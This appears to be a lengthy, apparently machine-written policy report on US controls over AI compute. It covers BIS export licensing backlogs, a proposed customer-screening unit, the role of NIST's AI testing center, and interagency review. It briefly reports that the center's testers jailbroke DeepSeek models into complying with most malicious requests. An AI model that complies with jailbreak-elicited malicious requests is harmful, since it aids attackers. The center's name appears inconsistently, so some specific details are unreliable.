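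Banks still have to identify the owners of business customers, so a legitimate company should have the paperwork ready for its compute provider. FinCEN may change this duty too. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to make three changes to banks' owner checks, which involve how often banks collect ownership information and owners' immigration status. If banks collect the information less often, the copy a customer gives its compute provider may be several years old. The unit should require providers to ask for current details, and to ask again when ownership changes.

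### Licenses as a queue

Exporters who need a license cannot ship until BIS decides on their application. In a July letter to Lutnick and Kessler, Warren (2026) complained that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that BIS had processed 30,500 applications, 20% fewer than its yearly average from 2019 to 2023.

These are BIS's own figures, but its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* also gives an average of 60 days for 2024, which Warren left out. So nearly all of the increase happened by the end of 2024, under President Biden. The 60-day figure is hard to check, since Warren was still asking for the 2024 annual report.

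BIS also pointed out that its 62-day average is well below the 90-day limit. This is a weak defense, because the average covers only applications that BIS has finished, so one pending for a year doesn't count until BIS decides it. The US-China Business Council's industry survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), describes applications pending for one to two years. Most of the companies surveyed said similar applications used to take one to three months.

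Bloomberg, as reprinted in Transport Topics, reported that the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25%. That seems to be a comparison with 2024, while Warren used the five-year average. If both are right, BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15%, which explains only part of the drop. If BIS also received 40,700 applications in 2024, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025 and decided 30,500, adding about 4,100 to the backlog.

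A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives a rough size for the pile:

$$\text{files in progress} = \text{files decided per day} \times \text{average days per file}$$

This comes to about 4,000 files at any time in fiscal 2023, when BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications, and about 5,200 in 2025, although BIS was handling fewer applications by then. Any files that nobody was working on would add to these totals.

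Chip companies waited longer than average. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported waits of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found much longer waits in early 2026. Of the exporters that answered, 56% reported an average wait of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. But the survey had just 31 usable responses, two-thirds of them from the chip industry. Trade associations distributed it, so companies with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

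| Average wait | Applications counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | All that BIS processed | Fiscal 2023 | Warren, from BIS |
| 60 days | All that BIS processed | 2024 | BIS |
| 62 days | All that BIS processed | 2025 | BIS |
| 76 days | Chip industry exports to allies | First half of 2025 | Trade association, in Transport Topics |
| Over 180 days, for 56% of firms | Mostly large chip and technology exporters | Survey of January–March 2026 | CSIS |

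More than 20 people familiar with the bureau described the causes of the delays to Bloomberg. Soon after the administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025. Kessler's personal reviews added to the wait, although he now has an IT system to speed them up. When companies complained, he told them to call him. Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. BIS handles around 120 applications per working day, so an official who spent five minutes on each would need ten hours a day. Experienced licensing staff also left, which made the delays worse.

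The person who defended the bureau called the account of Lutnick's involvement false, denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and partly blamed the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 for the lower number of decisions. The shutdown could reasonably explain some of the delay. If all work had stopped, applications already in the queue would have waited 43 days longer, and those that arrived during the shutdown about half that on average. This would add roughly ten days to the yearly figure, more than the whole rise from 2024 to 2025. But the shutdown can't explain the chip companies' 76-day average, which dates from the first half of the year.

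Some of the delay is also deliberate. The White House told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" were over, and BIS reported only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, against more than 2,100 under Biden. A government can reasonably want to grant fewer of these licenses, but it could refuse the applications, which would at least give applicants an answer. Several exporters told CSIS that their applications for China were stuck at the final stage, waiting for instructions from the bureau's leaders. Hiring more staff won't shorten that delay.

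### Reducing the load

The queue will probably grow in early 2027, as applications under the November rule arrive. Letting career staff decide routine cases, as CSIS recommended, would shorten it fastest. CSIS also suggested a public dashboard or quarterly report on whether BIS meets its deadlines. Either should show how long undecided applications have been waiting, since the official average leaves them out.

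Clear guidance reduces the licensing load because a company that is unsure about a rule may apply for a license just in case. BIS's five-page *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is a good example. It lists specific warning signs, such as a customer founded after the chip controls began in October 2022, a residential address for a large order, or an office next door to a listed company. BIS suggested that exporters get signed statements about who will use the chips and confirm them by visiting the data center or hiring an auditor. An exporter could hand most of the guidance to a sales team as a checklist.

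Guidance also has to be updated when the rules change. In the same document, BIS advised extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 7,000 H100s. A cluster at the November 2026 limit needs only about one megawatt. An exporter still using the 10-megawatt threshold could give only ordinary scrutiny to a data center that could exceed the new limit several times over.

Companies complain that the bureau now explains itself less. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes a department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with companies, and Miller & Chevalier also saw public engagement decline. In a CSIS survey, only 8% of respondents said BIS was very responsive. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which smaller companies can't easily afford. In the US-China Business Council survey,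 30% of companies thought that BIS largely kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% who thought the same of the other export-control agencies.

BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The high number may partly reflect how many companies were confused. The unit should publish its answers, with names removed, so that companies don't have to ask questions it has already answered. Automatic status updates would eliminate many of the other calls.

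Faster treatment for known companies also helps, provided that it doesn't lapse while officials are still deciding. For example, chip factories can more easily overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled if they know its designer. A designer can hold "authorized" status while applying to become "approved", in return for extra checks and quarterly reports. Since April 2026, this temporary status has expired 180 days after the designer applies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, the designer loses the status through no fault of its own. The unit could give a similar status for a year to customers that pass a full check, but if a customer requests renewal on time, the status should continue until officials decide.

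Pre-approval can replace many separate licenses with one thorough review. BIS created such a program for foreign data centers in October 2024 (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*). An operator that passes can receive advanced chips without a new license for each shipment. Reviewers look at the operator's security and customers, and the government can inspect the site. Pre-approval is probably the best use of scarce experts, because a data center may place dozens of orders while its owners and security stay much the same.

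A pre-approved data center that takes on a bad tenant can do more harm than a single mistaken license, so approval should end if the operator fails to report a large new customer. The government also should not grant approvals as diplomatic favors. Senator Warren objected that BIS had given the Emirati company G42 license-free access to advanced chips despite concerns about diversion to China, after Emirati officials and entities had invested in Trump family crypto ventures. Published criteria wouldn't prevent such a decision, but officials would have to show how the company met them.

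## Working with the standards and testing bodies

An official deciding the robotics company's case would have to know whether the provider had counted the compute correctly and whether a model trained with that much compute was likely to be dangerous. The unit would need to turn to NIST for the first question and mostly to its testing center, CAISI, for the second. Neither regulates companies, but a regulator can make their work binding by citing it in a rule. For example, federal agencies must use NIST's encryption standards, but most private companies don't have to.

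### What the unit would need

The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Product | Main users | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A method for counting compute, with worked examples | Compute providers, and the unit's rule writers | 90 days for a draft, and a final version before the customer checks begin |
| Test results showing which models are dangerous and how much compute they took | Staff who review the thresholds | Every six months, or five working days for an urgent question |
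| A graded security standard for data centers | Officials who approve foreign data centers, and the operators | Nine months |
| A tested method for checking where a chip is | Chipmakers, exporters and BIS agents | 90 days after Congress requires such checks |

Without a common counting method, two honest providers could report very different totals for the same order. If the robotics company's provider assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed, it would report about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If it assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it would report $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, which is over the threshold. NIST would also have to decide what counts as training. Developers use a lot of compute to generate training data for new models with older ones, and a company can start from a free model that someone else trained. The European Commission dealt with similar questions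 in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which accept estimates accurate to within 30%. NIST could probably adapt those guidelines in 90 days.

Test results would help the unit most if each score were reported with the model's training compute. For example, if a model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations gave real help with a biological weapon, rule writers would know that a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations was far too high for that danger.

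The unit would have to go elsewhere for tests of models' hacking abilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), sets up classified tests of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security design the process and only have to consult NIST. The unit could use the classified results inside the government but couldn't quote them in the published reasons for a rule.

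Several agencies are already working on data center security and could easily produce competing standards. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 assigned the work to Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce is not on that list. A proposed addition to the defense bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have the Defense Department build and test highly secure data centers in consultation with the NSA and CAISSI. The unit should ask NIST to turn this work into one public standard with several grades. In 2024 RAND, a think tank, proposed five grades of protection for model weights, from stopping amateur attackers to stopping the most capable states. Grades would let licensing officers require stricter security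 from a data center with 100,000 chips than from one with 800.

One way to locate a chip is to time its answers. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

$$\text{greatest distance} = \frac{\text{round-trip time} \times 200{,}000 \text{ km/s}}{2}$$

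A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. NIST would measure the method's errors and try to cheat it, for instance by copying a chip's secret key and leaving the copy in Singapore. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks, so a NIST method that took a year would miss that deadline.

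### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish test results.

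In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the center concentrated on national security and foreign models. It still did useful public work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's publicly downloadable models. When its testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

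The center lost two directors in 2026. Commerce hired one in April and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall was an interim choice, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

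The center also stopped publishing. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told the center to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press described the halt again in November, so it had lasted at least five months.

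In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, but a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. By November the center's officials had been "asked to informally report" to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously.

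Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The White House also helped direct the November remote-access rule, so its officials would be overseeing the tests as well as shaping the rules. That would make it hard for the unit to use the tests as an independent check on a rule the White House wanted.

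The center is also short of money, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 570 H100s for a year, fewer than a Chinese company can rent in Malaysia without triggering the November rule. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports.

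### Why developers cooperate

A developer has several reasons to let the center test an unreleased model. The government knows classified facts about weapons that the company's own testers don't. A good result reassures customers. Voluntary testing also weakens the case for making it compulsory, which may be partly why OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The company also takes little risk, because the center can't fine it or block a release. If the results went straight to a regulator, the company could offer the model later, leave out details of the training, or refuse testing altogether. The unit would lose information it had hoped to use, and the government might know less about dangerous models than before the unit existed.

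Developers have already seen how quickly a voluntary relationship can change. The June order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would disable them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It is unclear whether any CAISSI test contributed to that decision. Still, a unit inside BIS would work alongside officials who could impose such controls again, so developers would have good reason to ask where their test results were going.

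Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Some evidence points the other way. Leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in late September, more than three months after the Anthropic decision, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But signing an accord is a much smaller commitment for a company than handing over an unreleased model. The number of such models the center received before and after June would be a better measure, but the government has not published it. The government has also declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses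 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Ways to divide the roles

Aviation regulators faced much the same problem with pilots, who don't like to report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration can't use a report to punish the pilot unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Pilots and others have filed well over a million reports. The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because so few companies train frontier models that anyone in the industry could guess which one had just finished a model of a certain size, even with the name removed.

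The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration avoids the problem by buying cars from dealers, crashing them and publishing the results, all without asking manufacturers for permission. CAISI can do the same with any model that is on sale or free to download, as it did with DeepSeek's, and the unit could use those results without putting the voluntary agreements at risk. The drawback is that the government finds out about a danger only after the public has the model.

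Some members of Congress want to give outside auditors a larger role. A draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June, would require frontier developers to publish safety reports, report accidents to the center and submit to audits by organizations that the center licenses. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the penalty would be $1 million per violation, and industry has complained about the "aggressive auditing regime". Roll Call reports that the center would also collect license fees. In July, sponsors introduced the audits and safety reports as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

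These audits would reach American developers, whom the unit mostly can't reach under current law. But they would also make the center part of the regulator, and a company might hesitate to volunteer a model to an office that received its compulsory accident reports and licensed its auditors. If Congress wants audits, the unit would be a better place to run them.

It would probably be best to publish test results for released models by name, as is done with car crash tests, and to remove identifying details from results for unreleased models before sharing them, as NASA does with pilots' safety reports, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The unit could then get most of what it needs to set thresholds, because those depend on what models in general can do and rarely on one company's secrets.

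### The bill to put the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) with members of both parties on 18 June 2026. Its main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The Secretary would have to appoint a director within three months and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Within 180 days, the center would have to define which AI systems matter for national or economic security. It would test models under voluntary agreements and help NIST write voluntary standards, including for data center security and security features in hardware. The law would expire after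 five years.

The bill would not give the center any power to regulate. It also would not have prevented the halt in publication, since the director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to.

The most important clause for the unit would bar any federal, state, local or tribal government from using information that a company shares with the center to regulate the company's related activities. This is stricter than the aviation model because it has no exception for crimes or accidents. If a developer gave the center a model and testers found that it could help a novice make a nerve agent, the unit apparently couldn't use what the developer had shared as grounds for an order against the developer. It is less clear whether the clause covers the test score, which the center produced, or a new threshold that applies to every developer.

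An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), said that the bill would not change any existing duty to report information to regulators. The substitute of 22 June omits that sentence, so a company might argue that it had shielded a fact from regulators by telling the center first. The committee amended the substitute again before approving it, so the final wording may differ, but the unit should want that sentence restored.

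The committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to 0, according to Modern Action. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members postponed the funding dispute. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove the limit on expert hires, but withdrew both. The Great American AI Act draft would also provide $100 million a year, but only for three years.

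The bill's prospects this year look poor. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and no vote appears to have followed. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Obernolte would have to start again. The same committee approved an earlier Obernolte bill for a similar center in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, but it never became law.

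### A working agreement

The unit and the center could sign an agreement without waiting for Congress. Its core might be the following.

1. Who asks. The head of the unit sends written questions about a danger or a class of models, such as which models released this year can find unknown flaws in power-grid software. The center's director accepts or declines within five working days. The Secretary and the White House use the same form, and the center keeps a log of every request.
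2. Who tests. The center chooses the methods and the testers. The unit's staff do not attend tests of unreleased models. A tester who later joins the unit stays off cases involving those developers for two years.
3. Who sees the results. The unit sees everything on released models. On unreleased ones, it sees only figures that combine at least three developers, such as the range of compute among models that reached a certain score. Each developer sees its own results in full.
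4. What counts as an emergency. The two offices list the dangers in advance and show the list to developers before they share anything. If a test finds one, the center tells the developer at once and the head of the unit within 24 hours. The unit can then open an investigation, but it has to base any order on evidence that it gets with its own powers. Obernolte's bill would probably forbid even this use of the warning, so Congress would need to add an exception.
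5. What the center publishes. It releases its methods, and its results on released models within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If anyone outside the center delays or changes a report, the director records who did it and why, and sends the record to both parties on the committees that oversee NIST.
6. Who pays. The unit pays for the tests it requests. A single $2 million project would otherwise use up a fifth of the center's budget.
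7. What happens if the center can't do the work. When there is no permanent director, a named senior scientist can accept requests. The unit also keeps a contract with an outside evaluator for tests of released models. It should sign that contract early, since an outside laboratory may need months to get security clearances for its staff.

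## Working with the export-control and security agencies

NIST and its testing center can help the unit measure a customer's compute, but they can't help it find out who the customer is. In the robotics company's case, Defense may know that the Beijing director's laboratory works for the Chinese navy, and American diplomats may know how closely Singapore watches the state fund. Commerce already has a procedure for collecting such knowledge about exports. *Administration of Export Controls* (Executive Order 12981; Clinton, 1995) set its steps and deadlines. The order doesn't cover rented compute, but its procedure is the obvious one for the unit to copy.

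### How a license application moves up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days to check a new application, ask for missing information, and either decide the case or refer it. Its current rules, in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, call for deciding cases without referral "to the maximum extent possible". But Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each can waive that right for whole types of application, which the rules call a delegation of authority. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on a longer list that includes missiles and sanctions.

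A reviewing department has 10 days to say what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approving or denying the export license. If it recommends denial, it has to cite the law and regulation that support it. If it misses the deadline, it is treated as having no objection. When departments disagree, the case is escalated to higher levels of review.

| Step | Members | Who decides | Time | Who may appeal |
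|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Senior officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair alone | 14 days | Any reviewing department, within 5 days, if a Senate-confirmed or acting official signs |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from the same departments, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days | Any outvoted department, within 5 days, by letter from its head |
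| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days | Any outvoted secretary, within 5 days |
| President | | The President | No limit | Nobody |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA have seats at the first three levels but no votes. The time limits, including those for appeals, add up to exactly the 90 days that the order allows before a case must reach the President:

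$$9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90$$

The 90-day limit on a review excludes time spent waiting for the applicant to find documents, for American officials to check the buyer, or for a foreign government to consider a request for assurances. A review can therefore meet the limit and still take most of a year.

Commerce has the advantage in the first round of a dispute. Under a Commerce Department order, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair, who can't also serve as Commerce's representative on it. The other departments have to appeal if they disagree with the chair's decision. ECRA allows a majority vote at this level for a few technologies, including those designated "emerging" or "foundational". If advanced AI chips had that status, the other three departments could win a dispute there without an appeal. The time limit also looks less strict in practice,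 because the order gives the chair 14 days while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page lists 14 days as the time a decision takes "on average".

Votes at the higher levels can tie two to two, and the order has no tie-breaking rule. These levels had five voting members in 1995, but the fifth, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, merged into the State Department in 1999. The regulations still mention the agency.

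The larger weakness is that only the reviewing departments are penalized for delay. Defense gives up its objection if it doesn't respond within 30 days, but an application simply waits if Commerce doesn't act. Another secretary can get a stalled application moving by requiring Commerce to bring it before the cabinet-level board, though few secretaries will spend their time on a single shipment. The exporter has even less leverage, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. An exporter can speak in person at an Operating Committee session and has 20 days to reply if BIS plans to refuse the license.

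### Who goes on the Entity List

The same four departments, sometimes joined by Treasury, decide Entity List cases through the End-User Review Committee. (The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) now calls Defense "War" in its rules.) Adding a company takes a majority vote, so State, Defense and Energy can list one over Commerce's objection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a unanimous vote to remove a company or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

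If the members can't reach a majority in time, the case goes to the advisory committee, then the cabinet-level board, then the President, on the same timetable as a license. Even with every appeal, this takes at most 67 days after the chair circulates a proposal. But the chair, who comes from Commerce, has no deadline for circulating it, and BIS has no deadline for publishing the result, so a company could win three of the four votes and still not appear on the list.

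The committee's output has fallen sharply. BIS added 185 parties in 2013 and 465 in 2023, by GAO's count. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 in 2025, of which 82 came in March, 32 in September and 29 in October. The firm found none in the first half of 2026. In her July letter, Warren said there had been no additions since 9 October 2025. (One of her questions asks why there were "only" four in 2026, apparently a confusion with BIS's four Federal Register notices.)

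The next additions appear to be seven companies on 23 November 2026, more than 13 months after the previous batch. Three have Megaspeed in their names. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) cites a news report that a fourth, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

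The number of additions is a crude measure. Many of those in 2022 and 2023 followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and one smuggler with seven shell companies can account for seven entries. The committee can also have BIS inform an individual company by letter, and the count doesn't include those letters. Still, it's hard to believe that in over a year no company deserved to be listed.

Warren cited reports that more than 100 flagged companies had stayed off the list. She wrote in one passage that BIS refused to add them and in another that the Trump administration blocked BIS from doing so. The difference matters for the unit because the other three departments had the votes to overrule BIS, provided that Commerce circulated the proposals, but no voting rule would have overcome a block by the White House. The second account is at least plausible, since the administration also suspended the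 affiliates rule during trade talks with China. Warren asked whether the committees were still meeting regularly, which is probably the most useful question in her letter.

### What the reviewers could not see

A department needs to be able to read a file to give good advice on it. For its 2025 audit, GAO interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and found that the information they needed was spread across four systems.

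BIS works on license applications in CUESS, its own unclassified system, and refers them to the other departments through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. It keeps background reports and other supporting documents on a classified SharePoint site. When the departments disagree, BIS sends them further material by classified email before they meet. Defense officials said that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for every agency, but BIS uses it only to pass referrals back and forth.

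The background reports, called Bona Fides Information Reports, assess the risk posed by a foreign party to a deal. They would be the first thing to read about a company like Megaspeed. Defense and Energy officials told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could open the site and getting access for more people took time. BIS didn't upload the reports to USXPORTS, so Energy's reviewers sometimes didn't know a report existed.

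Some reviewers got around this by recommending that an application be denied, because the dispute that followed would get them more information. The dispute can add two weeks to an application that nobody really opposes, and it takes up a senior committee's time.

BIS accepted that no single system held everything. It suggested transferring documents automatically from CUESS to USXPORTS and building a classified portal that all reviewers could use. It had also asked Congress for $3.5 million to start modernizing its systems. BIS said that Defense was responsible for adding such functions to USXPORTS, so neither department's software changes will be much use until the other makes its own.

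The second complaint was about license conditions, which limit how a buyer may use what it receives. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. Defense staff learned of this by accident when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new ones.

BIS replied that it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven. For the other five, it relied on a memo about standard license terms that it had sent to the departments in 2014. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they covered items or uses that weren't part of the deal. Defense answered that the leaders of both agencies agreed the memo didn't let BIS act alone, and its licensing officials called the memo outdated and confusing.

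BIS may have been right about some of the wording. A license covers only the items and uses in the application, so a condition about anything else adds little. The three repeated assurances are more troubling. An exporter can give an honest assurance and later break it, and a written condition makes the breach easier to punish. Seven licenses is very few compared with the nearly 38,000 applications BIS processed in 2023, but these were disputed cases, and only the ones that Defense happened to notice.

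BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the committee instead of deleting the conditions. GAO wasn't convinced that this would help, because the committee had already settled the matter in Defense's seven cases before BIS made the change.

GAO recommended that Commerce give the reviewing departments access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing conditions they recommended, and agree with them on written guidance. A fourth recommendation concerned workforce planning. Commerce concurred with all of them. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and all remain open.

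### One decision-maker, a committee or a joint team

The unit could share decisions with the other departments in three main ways.

Under a lead-agency model, the head of the unit decides and the other departments advise. In theory this is the fastest arrangement, and it can't deadlock. It also makes clear who is responsible for a decision. But the outcome depends heavily on one person, and the audit shows that a lead agency can mishandle advice it finds inconvenient. The chair of the Operating Committee works in roughly this way, though other departments can appeal the chair's decisions.

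A voting committee protects the departments from one another. It is slower, even when the members agree, because somebody has to schedule the vote and brief four sets of officials. It also weakens accountability, since the public sees the joint decision but not how each department voted. Formal deadlock is a smaller problem, because a tie on the Entity List committee moves the case up a level, and the recent record suggests that a committee is more likely to fail by never voting.

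In a joint team, staff on loan from Defense, Energy, State and the intelligence agencies would work in the same office from the same file. This would solve most of the problems GAO found, because an analyst could ask a colleague whether a background report exists and see it without starting a dispute. The existing State-chaired groups that review missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological exports are similar, but they only advise. A joint team's weakness is that its members would lack clear authority to speak for their departments. If the Defense analyst cleared a customer that turned out to work for the Chinese military, the Secretary of Defense could say he was never consulted.

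People have argued for decades about how to organize export controls across agencies. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) recommended handling export controls through the same process as other national security policy, with technical groups at the bottom and a coordinating committee near the top. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2013) describes a licensing system split among Commerce, State and Treasury, which critics called too strict, too lax or cumbersome. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed a single licensing agency, but Congress never created one.

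For compute, the best arrangement is probably a mixture in which a joint team prepares each case, the head of the unit decides by a deadline, and a department that disagrees can appeal to a small committee. The decision would stand during the appeal. This would make one person responsible for each decision while keeping the other departments promptly informed.

Appeals would have to be much faster than they are now. If a case about the robotics company took all 90 days, three-quarters of the company's 120-day contract would have passed by the time it ended. The unit could instead allow five days for the departments' advice, two for its own decision, and seven for each of two appeals. The total would be 21 days, or about a sixth of the contract.

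### Which cases to share

Most reports from compute providers wouldn't need review by all four departments. The other three could sign delegations of authority letting Commerce handle the simple ones alone, as they already do for exports, and keep the right to look at the files afterward. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Case | Who decides | Who advises | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak warning signs that the customer's documents explain | Unit staff | Nobody | 3 days |
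| Large shareholder tied to the government of an arms-embargoed country | Head of the unit | Defense, State and intelligence agencies | 7 days |
| Possible work on nuclear weapons | Head of the unit | Energy, Defense and intelligence agencies | 7 days |
| Order to stop serving a current customer | Head of the unit | All three departments, after a temporary pause if the case is urgent | 7 days |
| Pre-approval of a foreign data center | End-User Review Committee | Unit and intelligence agencies | 30 days |

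The robotics company belongs in the second row because its state shareholder is reason enough to consult the Defense Department, even if everything else about the order looks ordinary.

The process in the last row already exists and would stay the same. When BIS created its program for trusted foreign data centers in 2024, it gave the reviews to the same committee that decides Entity List cases. The committee has 30 days from receiving a complete application, and a dissatisfied department can appeal, according to the rules as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The committee must be unanimous to approve an operator but needs only a majority to withdraw approval, which is a sensible default because one approval may cover dozens of shipments.

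A department that wants to refuse an export license can gain by stalling, but under customer checks, stalling helps whoever wants the customer to continue. The unit therefore needs the power to impose a short pause, perhaps 10 days, which only a majority of the departments could extend.

The customer can save its half-trained model during a pause, but leaving 20,000 chips idle for 10 days costs $9.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The unit should therefore order pauses rarely, and the mandate should specify who pays if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Otherwise the provider and the customer will argue about it in court.

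Conditions also need protection. If Defense agrees to clear the robotics company only on condition that it doesn't sublet chips, the unit should not be able to drop that condition without Defense's written consent. The case file should record who proposed each condition and who changed it.

### What the unit needs from intelligence agencies

For each referred customer, the unit needs to know who really controls the company, whether its directors or main clients work for a foreign military, whether it or anyone connected with it has tried to get restricted chips before, and whether its stated purpose is believable. An intelligence agency can often answer these narrow questions with a short judgment and a level of confidence, without sharing the intercepted message behind it.

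The intelligence agencies should not vote on cases. The 1995 order already denies the CIA a vote, and the reason still applies. If analysts vote on a case, other officials may wonder whether the analysts wrote their assessment to fit their vote.

The problem with background reports could be cheap to fix. The file that every reviewer opens should show that a classified report exists, how old it is and whom to ask for it. USXPORTS is classified, so it could carry such a notice without revealing anything to the public. A reviewer with the right clearance should then get the report within a day. The unit can build this into its own case system from the start, which will be much easier than connecting four old systems later.

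Secret evidence creates a separate problem when the unit refuses a customer. Under the export rules, BIS must tell an applicant why it intends to deny a license, but only as far as national security allows. A compute customer might learn only that the government has concerns about a shareholder, which gives it little to respond to. Whenever it can, the unit should give at least one unclassified reason for a refusal. An official who has full access to the secret material and had no part in the first decision should hear any challenge. The provider also needs an explanation it can act on, since its compliance staff will rarely have clearances.

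### Bringing in the countries that host data centers

American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and often need its help to find out who owns the tenants. For example, the Singaporean police can search Singapore's closed register of company controllers, but an American cloud company can't.

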